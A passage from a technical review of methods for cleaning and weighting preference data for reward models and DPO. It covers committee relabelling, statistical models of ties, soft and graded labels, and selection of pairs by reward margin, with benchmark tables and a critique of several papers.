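Another option is to use a committee of reward models trained on other data, as Yeh and colleagues did. The benchmark *Clean First, Align Later* compares such a committee, made up of six public reward models, with eight models trained on the dataset being cleaned. With the committee, it marks a label as wrong if most of the models contradict it. With the eight models, it marks a label as wrong if their average margin is among the lowest 10% to 40%, using whichever cutoff gave the best result. It then either flips these labels or removes the pairs. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the responses of Llama-3-8B after DPO.

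| Dataset | No cleaning | Own models, flip | Own models, remove | Outside models, flip | Outside models, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.33 | 7.01 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.13 | 6.48 | 3.18 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.21 | 6.53 | 5.46 | 6.83 |

Removing pairs that the outside committee voted against gave the best score on all four datasets. These scores may overstate the committee's advantage, since the reward model that scored the responses wasn't on the committee but could have been trained on similar data.

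Flipping labels with the dataset's own models lowered the score on three datasets and left it unchanged on UltraFeedback, whereas Wang and colleagues report gains. The benchmark used DPO instead of a separate reward model, which may explain part of the difference. The benchmark paper also notes that flipping can't repair a pair whose responses are both harmful or whose prompt is too vague for a good answer. In HelpSteer2, many of the pairs whose labels the committee voted against had vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Removing pairs by margin has its own problems, which a later section discusses.

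Outside models can share biases too, so some developers also rely on labels that people have checked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A label from the unverified pool stays only if it agrees with this model and with either a group of AI judges or the best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed. For Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025), the developers used an ensemble to relabel about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which they used only in the first stage of reward model training. The second stage used about 350,000 better pairs. When the ensemble disagreed with a human label in that set, the developers moved the pair back to the first stage.

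## Ties and graded labels

An ensemble of reward models can estimate that two responses are about equally good, but the annotator often knew this already and had no way to record it. Developers can fix this by letting annotators declare a tie or rate how much better one response is, for example "slightly" or "significantly". The usual loss doesn't account for either kind of label, so the model of preferences behind it has to change too.

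Developers who do collect ties often throw them away, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Chen and colleagues report that, more recently, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs where one response was rated "better" or "significantly better", and Qwen2's developers paired the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring one. Such filtering keeps close pairs with arbitrary labels out of the data, but it also loses the evidence ties provide that two responses should have similar scores.

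### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. They imagined a judge who perceives the margin m with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. If λ = e^score is the strength of a response and ν = e^α, the three outcomes for responses i and j have the probabilities

P(i wins) = λ_i / (λ_i + νλ_j)

P(j wins) = λ_j / (λ_j + νλ_i)

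P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_iλ_j / [(λ_i + νλ_j)(λ_j + νλ_i)].

When ν = 1, the model allows no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry. When ν = 3, two equal responses, each with λ = 1, each win with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 and tie with probability (9 − 1)/(4 × 4) = 1/2. Chen and colleagues use ν = 3 because they assume evenly matched responses tie half the time.

Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. With D = λ_i + λ_j + 2ν√(λ_iλ_j), the probabilities are

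P(i wins) = λ_i / D, P(j wins) = λ_j / D, P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_iλ_j) / D.

Setting ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry, and setting ν = 1 makes equal responses tie half the time. The table compares the two models at these settings.

| True margin | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

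The effect of dropping ties depends on which model of ties is correct. Under Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is λ_i/λ_j, as in Bradley–Terry, so a reward model trained on the remaining labels still learns the correct margin. Under Rao–Kupper, the remaining labels favour the better response too often. At a true margin of 2, the better response wins 94% of the remaining comparisons instead of 88%, and the fitted margin is 2.80.

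### Training DPO with ties

Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with each of these models in DPO and tested the results on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 of each for French. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a DPO model to find the closest pair for each prompt and treated it as a tie, so about 15% of the pairs were ties.

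Adding tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response marked as chosen, made results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson variants of DPO, adding ties kept the model closer to the reference model, and the best translation and summarization results were about as good as with plain DPO on clear pairs alone.

The difference is clearer in the models' margins on new Chinese–English pairs. The table gives the means and standard deviations at β = 0.1.

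| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Their average margin was near zero only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. When the Rao–Kupper probabilities were used to sort pairs into clear pairs and ties, this model correctly classified 33% of the ties and 87% of the clear pairs, compared with 72% and 74.5% for the model trained with Rao–Kupper.

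Davidson's model with ν = 1 is equivalent to giving ties a soft label of one half, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, apart from the scale of the margin and the loss. Its denominator D is (√λ_i + √λ_j)², so the probability of a win is σ(m/2)² and that of a tie is 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore twice the soft-label loss at half the margin, with a target of 1 for wins and one half for ties. In DPO, halving the margin is the same as halving β, so a developer could get the same result with soft labels by adjusting β and the learning rate.

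Rao–Kupper pulls the scores of tied responses together more strongly than Davidson or a soft label of one half. At a margin of 2, the derivative of the loss for a tie is 0.67 under Rao–Kupper, 0.38 with the soft label, and 0.23 under Davidson. This may be why tied pairs have the smallest spread under Rao–Kupper.

### Do forced choices distort preference strength?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that reward models learn the wrong margins when annotators can't declare a tie. They assume that judgements follow the Rao–Kupper model and that annotators pick a response at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The share of labels for response i is then P(i wins) + ½P(tie), and a Bradley–Terry model trained on these labels learns the margin

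m + log{[2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−m)] / [1 + ν² + 2νe^(−m)]}.

The logarithm has the opposite sign to m, so the learned margin is too small. At ν = 3, a true margin of 2 becomes 1.61, and the error never exceeds log(10/6), or 0.51.

The formula follows from the assumptions, but it depends heavily on the one about random choices. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie has still perceived a small difference. If the judge must pick a winner, they can go by that difference, and the probability of choosing response i is then exactly σ(m), as in the Bradley–Terry model with no distortion. The table compares this case with other ways of breaking ties, using ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson.

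| How annotators break ties | Learned margin, true margin 0 | Learned margin, true margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint impression, Rao–Kupper | 0 | 2.00 |
| At random, Rao–Kupper | 0 | 1.61 |
| At random, Davidson | 0 | 1.00 |
| Longer response in 80% of ties, Rao–Kupper | 0.62 for the longer one | 2.29 if the better one is longer, 1.15 if it is shorter |

Under the Davidson model, breaking ties at random halves every margin, so the error grows with the margin and has no upper limit. In the bottom row, the forced choice creates a preference between equal responses. A correction that assumed random tie-breaking would increase this false margin from 0.62 to 0.81.

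Random choices also waste labels. When two responses are evenly matched and ν = 3, a developer who forces a choice needs twice as many labels to measure the margin as precisely as one who allows ties.

Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties to test their assumptions with, so they used two language models to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Yet their experiments mostly use ν = 5, which implies many more ties. They cite the ensemble of Wang and colleagues, in which 83.6% of the pairs had an average margin between −0.6 and 2.94. At ν = 5, even a pair with a learned margin of 2.94 has a 9% chance of a tie, so at least 7% of all pairs should be ties. The language models labelled at most about 2% as ties, though they may pick a winner more readily than people do.

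Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for existing datasets without ties, but as printed it seems to work in the wrong direction. It converts the model's margin into a larger "true" margin and uses that in the ordinary loss. Training then stops when the larger margin fits the labels, which leaves the model's own margin too small. In the example with a true margin of 2, the model would end up at 1.28 instead of 1.61. To recover the correct margin, the loss would have to shrink the model's margin before comparing it with the labels.

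The correction nevertheless beat plain DPO in the paper's tests. A 160-million-parameter model correctly predicted 60% of held-out labels at ν = 5, compared with 53% for plain DPO, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 54% to 56% of decided comparisons against plain DPO. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, removing the distortion can't explain these gains.

Another experiment used training data that mixed pairs Llama 3 or Qwen2 had labeled as ties with various amounts of other data. The advantage of the loss that models ties grew with the share of ties and was clearest when all the pairs were ties. But DPO starts with all margins at zero, where this loss has zero gradient for a tie, so training on ties alone should leave the language model unchanged. Its advantage over plain DPO in that case shows that training on arbitrary labels does harm, but not that the model learned anything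 useful from ties.

### From a quality gap to a soft label

A tie option separates equal responses from unequal ones but doesn't record how large a difference is. Bradley–Terry models estimate the size from how often judges agree, which can be misleading. If two answers are identical except for one typo, almost everyone will choose the clean one, although it is only slightly better, and binary labels will then push the scores far apart. A grade of "slightly better" can prevent this. It would also suit the boiling water comparison, in which a short but correct answer lost to a fuller explanation.

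Kim and colleagues turn the difference between two quality ratings into a soft label,

q = σ(γ × gap),

where γ is a constant that they tune on validation data. In their illustration, two poems rated 10 and 1 have a gap of 9 and a soft label of 0.95, while poems rated 10 and 7 have a gap of 3 and a soft label of 0.7. These values correspond roughly to γ = 0.3. Training on a soft label stops at the margin log[q/(1 − q)], which here is γ × gap, so the reward difference becomes proportional to the difference in ratings. With a large γ, the soft labels become almost hard again. At γ = 2.2, a gap of 3 gives a target above 0.99.

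The table gives MT-Bench scores for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback and on SHP. For SHP, the net number of votes from Reddit users served as the rating.

| Training method | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Plain DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Plain DPO without small gaps, best cutoff | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Soft labels from the gap | 7.53 | 7.23 |

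Soft labels improved the model on SHP, where plain DPO made it worse. The gain of 0.13 on UltraFeedback is less convincing. When Kim and colleagues removed only the pairs with equal ratings (6% of the data), plain DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Either these ties were very useful, which would contradict what Chen and colleagues found, or scores vary so much between runs that a gain of 0.13 means little. Label smoothing scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback.

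The method also works for separate reward models. On RewardBench, the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward model rose from 73.3% to 74.6%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%. In DPO, soft labels reduced the calibration error on a set of older preference data from 0.20 to 0.10.

Soft labels from ratings can't correct a rating that puts the worse response first, because the higher-rated response always receives a target of at least one half. Soft labels from an ensemble vote can reverse the preference in such a pair. When ratings are missing, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the rating gap from how similar the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, similar responses tended to have closer ratings, but the gaps varied a lot.

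Geometric averaging, which Furuta and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses soft labels in another way. It replaces the probability of each response in DPO with a weighted geometric mean of both probabilities. For the chosen response, the weights are q and 1 − q, and for the rejected response they are reversed. This multiplies the margin by 2q − 1, so the loss is

−log σ((2q − 1)m).

This loss has the same derivative as the ordinary soft-label loss when the margin is zero. But a tie, with q = 0.5, never affects training, so it can't pull two scores back together. For any q above 0.5, training keeps widening the margin, though more slowly when q is close to 0.5.

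### Grades without ratings

Annotators can also grade how strongly they prefer one response to the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common ways to use such grades. Meta's Llama 2 developers subtracted a larger number from the reward margin for stronger preferences. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade. Apple's developers gave each grade a fixed soft label.

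HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) compares reward models trained on ratings with those trained on preferences. NVIDIA collected graded preferences between responses that annotators had already rated, so both kinds of label covered the same text. Its best reward model was trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the numbers for each grade by intuition. Their own method learns the boundaries between grades from the data. With three grades in each direction and one for "about equal", six thresholds divide the possible margins into seven intervals. If a grade's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

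σ(b − m) − σ(a − m),

where a is −∞ for the lowest grade and b is ∞ for the highest. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed grade, plus a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Without the penalty, a model that puts every pair in the right interval could keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores and thresholds together. With a single threshold on each side, at −α and α, the formula is the Rao–Kupper model.

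Suppose the thresholds for the three positive grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The table gives the derivative of each loss for a pair whose current margin is 2. As before, a negative value means that a training step widens the margin.

| Loss | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 or 1 from the margin | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| Multiply the loss by 3 or 1 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
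| Geometric averaging, same soft labels | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Learned thresholds | −0.73 | +0.44 |

Only the soft label and the learned thresholds reduce the margin when it is too large for a slight preference. With the learned thresholds, training on "slightly better" pairs moves the margin toward 1, the middle of that grade's interval. The highest grade's interval has no upper limit, so training on that grade keeps pushing the scores apart, as it does with a hard label.

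Afsharrad and colleagues define the grade "about equal" to include cases where the annotator is unsure which response is better. The two responses may then differ greatly in quality, for example if one contains a false claim that the annotator can't check, but the loss still pulls their scores together.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Across the six combinations, learned thresholds symmetric around zero averaged 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for multiplying the loss, 75.4% for subtracting a margin and 73.8% for fixed soft labels. The symmetric thresholds beat all three alternatives in three of the six combinations. Letting the thresholds differ between the two directions lowered the average to 75.1%.

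The learned thresholds also predicted the grades more accurately. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model gave the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained the rival reward models first and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16% and 49%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how far apart the two scores were when a model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly. The average gap was 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for the new method, which they take as evidence of better calibration. But the penalty on the thresholds also limits the size of all scores, so part of the difference may be only a change of scale.

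### A noise test for graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues then added noise to the HelpSteer2 labels and retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with symmetric thresholds. They replaced some grades with random ones in one test and moved some grades up or down by one step in the other. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. The last column is an estimate of how many labels the random grades reversed, assuming none of the original labels were ties.

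| Labels changed | One step up or down | Random grade | Labels reversed by random grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| All | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

A random grade has a 3/7 chance of reversing the original preference, so replacing half the labels with random grades flips only about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. When all the grades were random, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

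Moving a grade by one step can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference, so the small effect on accuracy is unsurprising. Accuracy was higher with all of the grades moved (84.6%) than with three-quarters of them moved (80.8%), which suggests that chance alone can shift a result by several points. All the experiments used one random seed, so the 1.7-point lead over the best rival in the main comparison could also be partly due to chance.

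Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train with any of the other losses on the corrupted labels, so their test doesn't show whether learned thresholds handle noise better than those losses do.

### Recording whether a response is good

Even a detailed grade comparing two responses doesn't show whether either is acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines preferences with a label of good, normal or bad for each response. Its reward model gives each response a probability distribution over a set of ratings instead of a single score. The model computes the probability that the chosen response is preferred as the probability that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

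Without quality labels, this approach handles ties no better than a hard label. If two equally good responses each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, the chosen one receives the higher rating only a quarter of the time, so training moves their distributions apart.

Quality labels limit how far training can push apart the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Each label corresponds to a range of ratings, and training concentrates a response's probability within that range. If both responses are good, the chosen one can move to the top of the good range and the rejected one to the bottom, but the loss does not push the rejected response out of the range. This directly addresses false negatives whose pair label is correct. For four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quality labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. But these benchmarks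 mainly test whether a model ranks responses correctly, not whether it gives acceptable responses similar scores.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 (2025) does test this, using questions that have several correct answers. Its score combines two conditions: the reward model should rate every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated correct answers.

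Suppose the question asks for a prime number below 10, and a reward model scores the correct answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 at 4.0, 3.6, 3.9 and 3.7. If the wrong answer 9 scores 3.5, the model meets the first condition because every correct answer scores higher. It fails the second because the correct answers differ by up to 0.4, while the lowest of them is only 0.1 above the wrong one. If 9 scored 1.0, the model would meet both conditions.

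## Filtering pairs by reward margin

Most existing datasets record only which response an annotator chose, without a grade or a tie option. The simplest way to handle such data is to score both responses with an existing reward model and keep the pair only if the margin exceeds a threshold. This requires no new loss function or estimate of the flip rate, and training on fewer pairs takes less compute. Retrieval researchers use similar cutoffs to decide which documents they can safely treat as negatives.

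### What a threshold cannot tell apart

The filter can use the signed margin or its absolute value, which is the same regardless of which response scored higher. The table shows the results of both versions, with a threshold of 1, on five invented pairs.

| Pair | Margin | Signed margin | Absolute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, obvious difference | +3.0 | Kept | Kept |
| Tie | +0.1 | Removed | Removed |
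| Correct label, subtle difference | +0.2 | Removed | Removed |
| Flipped label, obvious difference | −3.0 | Removed | Kept |
| Flipped label, reward model makes the same mistake | +2.0 | Kept | Kept |

Neither version distinguishes the tie, whose label is arbitrary, from the subtle pair, whose label is correct. The subtle pair might be two long proofs, one with a sign error. In the bottom row, the annotator and the reward model might both have preferred the longer response.

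Errors in the scores make it even harder to separate ties from subtle preferences. Suppose the measured margin is the true margin plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A signed threshold of 1 then removes 84% of ties, but also 69% of correctly labelled pairs with a true margin of 0.5. The ties that pass have an average measured margin of about 1.5, so they look like clear preferences. Raising the threshold to 2 removes 98% of the ties and 93% of the subtle pairs.

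A threshold therefore works best when most of the wrong labels are on close pairs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, their filter helped against that kind of noise but not against randomly flipped labels.

### Preference Difference

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, base their case for large margins on the fact that most pairs have only one label. If judges would prefer the chosen response with probability p, the ideal loss is the soft-label loss with p as its target. The hard-label loss differs from it by (1 − p)m in size. Averaged over the dataset, the squared error is, according to the paper,

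[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(m²).

Lin and colleagues conclude that the error is smallest when preferences are strong (p has a high average) and consistent (p has a low variance).

The formula multiplies two averages as if p and m were unrelated. But Lin and colleagues also estimate p as σ(m), which makes the error for a single pair mσ(−m). This error is zero for a tie, rises to 0.28 at a margin of about 1.3 and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3, so ties would be the least harmful pairs. The argument works better for the derivative of the loss, which determines what the model learns. The error in the derivative is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.12 when p is 0.88. Both versions of the argument require p to be at least one half, so they don't cover flipped labels.

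Lin and colleagues train an initial reward model on the whole dataset, compute the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and keep the share of pairs with the largest differences. To check this measure, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time for more than half of the pairs and agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it was unanimous for fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the labels less than 50% of the time.

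GPT-4 contradicted 17% of the labels in the top fifth, and some of these labels could be confident mistakes by the annotators. An absolute threshold keeps such pairs with the wrong label even when the reward model ranks them correctly.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained language model's responses to the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF test set. The bottom row uses DPO, and the others use reinforcement learning with a reward model. The percentages in brackets are the shares of data that gave the best results.

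| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering beat training on all pairs by 5 to 11 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues tried several shares of the pairs and report the best one for each model. The random subsets had the same advantage but did clearly worse.

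It is less clear why filtering helped. The Llama 2 reward models trained on filtered pairs were about as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on random subsets, but the average probability they gave to the labelled winner increased as the filter became stricter. Errors in the test labels may hide some improvement in ranking, but the filter also seems to have widened the reward margins. Wider margins alone can change the result of reinforcement learning, because they increase the weight of the reward relative to the usual KL penalty.

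### How selection inflates margins

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this widening for DPO. In its model, a label depends on the true margin plus an error, which may come from a human annotator or a faulty reward model. The error brings the average preference closer to one half and shrinks the learned margins, much as random flips do. Selecting pairs by the observed margin, which includes the error, favours pairs where the error happened to support the label, which inflates the learned margins.

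Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The label is based on a margin of 4 half of the time and a margin of 0 otherwise. The better response wins with an average probability of (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74, which gives a learned margin of 1.05, about half the true value. A filter that requires an observed margin above 1 keeps only the cases where the error was +2, so the learned margin becomes 4, twice the true value.

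In theory, the two effects need not cancel. Deng and colleagues warn that margins can grow without limit if every selected pair is labelled in the right direction, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. When they trained two models on 6,000 large-margin pairs with β = 0.01, which only weakly ties a model to its starting point, the models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, fell by more than 10 points.

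### Combining two margins

Deng and colleagues' selection method, BeeS, uses two reward margins because different reward models often disagree about the same pair. One margin comes from a public reward model. The other comes from the implicit reward of a small language model that they first train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. On UltraFeedback, the two margins were only weakly related, and some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative margin from the public model.

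BeeS converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1 on a linear scale, with −2 as the lower limit and an upper limit that depends on the data. It then combines the two numbers a and b into

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

and keeps the pairs with the highest results. With an upper limit of 6, two margins of 4 become 0.75 each and combine to 0.9. Margins of 5 and −1 become 0.875 and 0.125 and combine to only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly.

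To compare selection rules, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
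| Most negative external margin | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero were somewhat less useful than random pairs, as expected if many are ties. Pairs with strongly negative margins did much more damage, which suggests that many of their labels were flipped. This is strong evidence against using absolute margins, which would group the best pairs with the worst.

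The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the reward model. Selecting by the implicit margin worked very well on HH-RLHF but did worse than random selection on Reddit summaries. Selecting by the external margin did slightly worse than random selection on HH-RLHF, which Deng and colleagues attribute to preferences unlike those in the reward model's training data.

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the training loss fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on pairs with the most positive ones, and stayed high only on pairs with margins near zero. This contradicts the view that pairs with negative margins are difficult to learn, which researchers often assume and for which Deng and colleagues cite *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (2025). A consistent set of reversed labels is as easy to learn as a correct one,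 so a low training loss doesn't show that the labels are right.

In larger experiments, Deng and colleagues used BeeS to keep about 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, was 17.3% with all pairs, 12.3% with a random tenth and 19.5% with the selected tenth. The random tenth's low score shows that the gain did not come simply from training for fewer steps. Across seven combinations of models and data, the selected tenth beat the full dataset by 0.2 to 8.0 points.

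### How bad should the rejected response be?

Developers who generate their own pairs can choose the margin directly. Many pair the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring one, as Qwen2's developers did. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this method eventually performs worse as the number of samples grows. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 42.0% with 400.

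Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven of them: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven form 21 possible pairings, and for each of four starting models, they trained a separate DPO model on each pairing. The table shows the results for pairings in which the chosen response was the highest-scoring one.

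| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One deviation below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| One deviation above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Two deviations above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
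| No DPO training | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |

Rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean reward worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one for all four models, though the gain was only 0.7 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Pairs with small reward margins gave much worse results. If a response two standard deviations above the mean is already good, rejecting it creates a false negative, and the model learned little from such pairs.

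Xiao and colleagues suggest that very large margins saturate the loss and that models overfit to extreme responses. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Saturation probably isn't the whole explanation, because if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and replacing it reduces the total margin by only about one-seventh. It seems more likely that the lowest-scoring responses are unusual, or that the reward model misjudges them, and that learning to avoid them teaches the trained model little about ordinary answers.

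The rejected response's position also seems to matter less than the title suggests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, any position from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean gave nearly the same result. Xiao and colleagues' final method uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for the response two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it is on average only 1.2 below the mean. With 400 samples, this method still reached 49.1%, seven points more than pairing the highest with the lowest.

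### Margin and distance

A large margin may also come with many differences that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the margin by the distance between the responses:

[σ(m) − 0.5] / (e + d + 1).

Here m is the reward model's margin, e is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and d is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. For the same margin, a pair with e = 100 and d = 20 scores nearly six times as high as one with e = 500 and d = 200. The measure tends to give higher scores to pairs in which one answer corrects a mistake in an otherwise similar answer than to pairs that also differ in length and tone.

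Across many training sets, the correlation between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement after DPO was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. The log-probability difference alone correlated almost as strongly, at −0.55, so DCRM predicts the improvement only slightly better. The margin is still essential for selecting pairs. In one test, removing it from DCRM lowered the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the responses in the selected pairs then hardly differed.

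Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to re-pair existing responses. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on its own responses, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%, even though the average reward margin fell by 15%. For Llama 2, the gain was only 0.05 points. Huang and Goyal suspect its responses were already so similar that there was little distance between them to remove.

Another of their comparisons shows how much the direction of a label matters. They paired responses from a stronger and a weaker model, then labelled the pairs either with a reward model or by always choosing the stronger model's response. The reward model preferred the stronger model's response in only about 70% of pairs, so the fixed rule reversed about 30% of the reward model's labels. The Llama 3.2 model's win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0% with the reward model's labels but fell to 10.3% with the fixed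 rule, which also led it to pick up the stronger model's stylistic habits, such as using emojis.

### Whether the studies really disagree

The advice to take the largest margins seems to contradict the findings of Xiao and colleagues and of Huang and Goyal because the studies select different things. Deng and colleagues mostly choose between prompts, each with one fixed pair, so the margin mainly indicates whether the label is reliable. When a developer chooses between many responses to the same prompt, the reward model has already ranked them, and a still larger margin makes the label only slightly more certain. Deng and colleagues also removed outliers with extreme margins before testing selection by a single margin. The studies agree that pairs with a margin near zero are poor training data for DPO.

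A pair can be useful even when its two responses are similar. Deng and colleagues also tested pairs whose responses scored almost equally on a measure of overlap with the prompt. These pairs reached a 90.0% win rate on HH-RLHF, nearly as high as BeeS, while pairs with reward margins near zero reached only 77% to 81%. This fits the idea behind DCRM that the most useful pairs have responses that are close in wording but clearly different in quality.

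Most of this evidence comes from DPO, and it may not apply to separate reward models. DPO has to make good responses more likely, and obvious examples can be enough for that. A reward model also has to compare responses that are all fairly good, especially late in reinforcement learning. A margin threshold removes the pairs that would teach it this. Of the three studies that filter or choose pairs by margin, only Lin and colleagues trained reward models, and ranking accuracy was the measure that didn't improve.

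Whether to remove a low-margin pair also depends on the source of its label. Removing a pair loses little information if human annotators chose between two nearly equal answers. But if an exact checker compared two solutions that differ by one sign, the label is reliable and the pair may be especially informative. *MARS* (2026) augments low-margin pairs instead of removing them, which makes sense if their labels are mostly right. Augmenting a tie, however, would only create more pairs with arbitrary labels.

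### From Skywork-Reward to Skywork-Reward-V2

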